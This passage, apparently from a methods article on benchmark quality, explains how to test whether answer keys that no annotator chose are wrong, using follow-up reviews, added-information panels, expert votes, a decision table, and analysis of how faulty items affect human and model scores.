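Guo's results for VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures, are closer to preference data. Each question has ten human answers, and the most common one is the official answer. Guo calls that answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten people gave it. The official answer was disputed for 19% of all questions, but for 66% of those that six models all missed. On a benchmark about taste, the floor might likewise contain a high share of items on which people disagree, even if the developers recorded every vote correctly.

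### Asking whether the key is valid

A vote makes an annotator choose one response, so it can't show whether that person would also accept the key. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses a second round of annotation to check this directly. Four annotators first labelled 500 items according to whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. They could give more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each.

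At least a month later, the same four people saw all the labels and reasons for each item, including their own, without names. They judged whether the reason made sense for the label in each of the 1,933 pairs. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepts their own reason for it. By this definition, 129 of the 878 different labels were errors (calculated from the published counts). Many items still had more than one valid label.

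The results also show that a lack of votes is weak evidence of a wrong label. Of the 100 labels with the fewest votes, 42 were errors, well above the 15 expected in a random 100, but somebody still stood by the other 58 after reading everyone's reasons.

People don't always agree about which reasons are bad. In one item, newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each according to the text, and can cost as much as $5 according to the statement. One annotator called this a contradiction because the price in the text was 5 or 6 cents. That annotator later rejected their own reason, but two of the other three accepted it. The label is an error under the definition above, but a majority vote of the other annotators would have kept it.

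To use this method on a preference benchmark, developers would write a reason for the key and collect reasons for the distractors from the annotators who chose them. Reviewers would then judge each response with its reason, without knowing which is the key, and could accept one, several or none. The method matters most for two-option items, where the original votes don't show why people rejected the key.

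A developer's carefully written reason could persuade a reviewer who would never have thought of it, so although the answers help explain an item, developers shouldn't add them to the original votes.

Reviewers may also become too suspicious if they see only doubtful items. One way to check for this is to mix in easy items, as *BioEVAL* did. Its experts received a shuffled list of the 20 hardest questions and the 20 that every model had answered correctly. They voted to keep the hard questions 36% of the time and the easy ones 78% of the time. The gap suggests that the hard questions were worse, but even the easy ones drew a good deal of criticism.

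One reviewer per item isn't enough. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), doctoral students reviewed 250 physics questions where the grader had rejected a model's answer, and decided whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and agreed on 71% of them. In 19 of the 56 disagreements, one student blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. A third review settled these cases.

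### Adding information and asking experts

If reviewers say that an item lacks information, developers can test this by recruiting new annotators and adding the missing fact for half of them. The other half should see the original version, because a new panel might choose the keyed answer even without the fact. If only the group with the added fact chooses the keyed answer, the item lacked information.

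Such gaps seem common and easy to repair. For the medical and legal tests in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, one expert wrote each question and a second answered it without seeing the first's answer. A third reviewed the disagreements. This led to corrections in about 20% of cases, often to resolve an ambiguity or add a missing condition.

For items that need knowledge or unusual care, a single blind vote from an expert can be very informative. In the earlier example, an item had a 39% chance of having a wrong key. If an expert finds the best response to such items 90% of the time, that chance falls to about 2% when the expert chooses the key and rises to about 86% when the expert chooses a distractor. A vote for the key is stronger evidence because an expert who errs only 10% of the time is unlikely to choose the same wrong option as the developers.

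Experts are less useful when the disagreement is about taste, since other people may prefer a different response, as the crowdworkers in MultiPref sometimes did. To test for a shared bias, developers need annotators from a different background. They should also compare versions of the item that remove the suspected cause, for example by cutting both responses to the same length.

### When to keep, correct or drop an item

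| Result of the follow-up | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept the key and reject the distractors, or blind experts choose the key | Hard item | Keep |
| Reviewers reject the key and accept one distractor | Wrong key | Correct the key and collect new votes |
| Reviewers accept the key and a distractor | Equally good answers | Accept both answers or drop the item |
| Reviewers reject every response | No good answer | Rewrite or drop |
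| Annotators choose the key once they have an extra fact | Missing information | Add the fact and keep |
| People from another background choose the key | Shared bias or a real difference in taste | Keep if the key reflects the people whose preferences the benchmark is meant to measure |
| New annotators from the same pool choose the key | Chance | Keep |

A corrected key needs votes from new annotators because, as in PersonaFeedback, the old votes helped to choose it.

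The right action also depends on what the key is supposed to represent. If developers inserted a factual error into one response, the other can be the right answer even if every annotator overlooked the error. If a benchmark claims to measure what most people prefer, a key that most people reject is wrong, even if there is a good reason for it. Four votes aren't enough to establish that most people reject the key. Even if exactly half the population preferred it, four people would all reject it 6% of the time, and developers picked out the item because of those votes. They should decide from the votes of new annotators.

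When the answer key is a real user's recorded choice, annotators cannot overrule it. But the user's preference may have been temporary, so developers can ask the user again and drop the item if the answer changes.

Dropping every item on which no annotator finds the answer is quicker than reviewing them, but it also discards sound items. In the example with 1,000 items, it would remove 16 items with wrong keys and 25 sound items, nearly all of them hard. It would also leave four items with wrong keys in the benchmark, because at least one annotator chose the keyed answer on each.

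### Limits on human and model scores

If no annotator chooses the keyed answer to an item, the majority vote can't match the key, so the share of such items limits majority-vote accuracy. If that share is 4.1%, the panel can score at most 95.9%, even if some of those items have wrong keys. A score of 94% would then be close to the panel's maximum and wouldn't mean that people misjudge 6% of the items.

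The limit for models is different. If 2% of the keys are wrong, a model that always chooses the best response will score 98%, and it can score higher only by choosing some of the wrong keys. Harris and colleagues estimate a limit of about 97% for their benchmark, because a model that faces two equally good answers will choose the key about half the time. People without specialist training scored 88% using a search engine. Only one person answered each question, so there is no way to tell from these answers which questions everyone would have missed.

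Items that no annotator answers correctly can also make a model look better than people. Suppose annotators average 80% on 1,000 items and a model scores 82%. If there are 41 such items and the model matched the key on 20 of them, its whole lead comes from those 20. Without the 41 items, both score 83.4%. The model may have picked up a real distinction that people missed, or it may have learned the habits of whoever wrote the keys. The lead is meaningful only if the follow-up confirms the 20 keys.

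Removing items only because no annotator answered them correctly would be unfair to the model. It always raises the human score, since the annotators earned nothing on those items, but the model may lose points it deserved. Developers should remove only the items that the follow-up found faulty, and report the human and model scores before and after the removal.

Wrong labels can cost a model points on some items and give it undeserved points on others. Guo rescored the best model on part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark made from images that another classifier had misclassified. With corrected labels, the model gained credit for 26% of the images previously marked wrong and lost credit for 13% of those previously marked right. These changes nearly cancelled out, so its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

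Rankings are often less sensitive. *From Small to Large* points out that an item every model misses lowers all their scores equally and so can't change their order. The review found a doubtful key for 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Removing these and the 65 doubtful questions that every model missed did not change the ranking of the twelve models. An item on the human floor can still affect the ranking, because some models may choose the key even when no annotator does.
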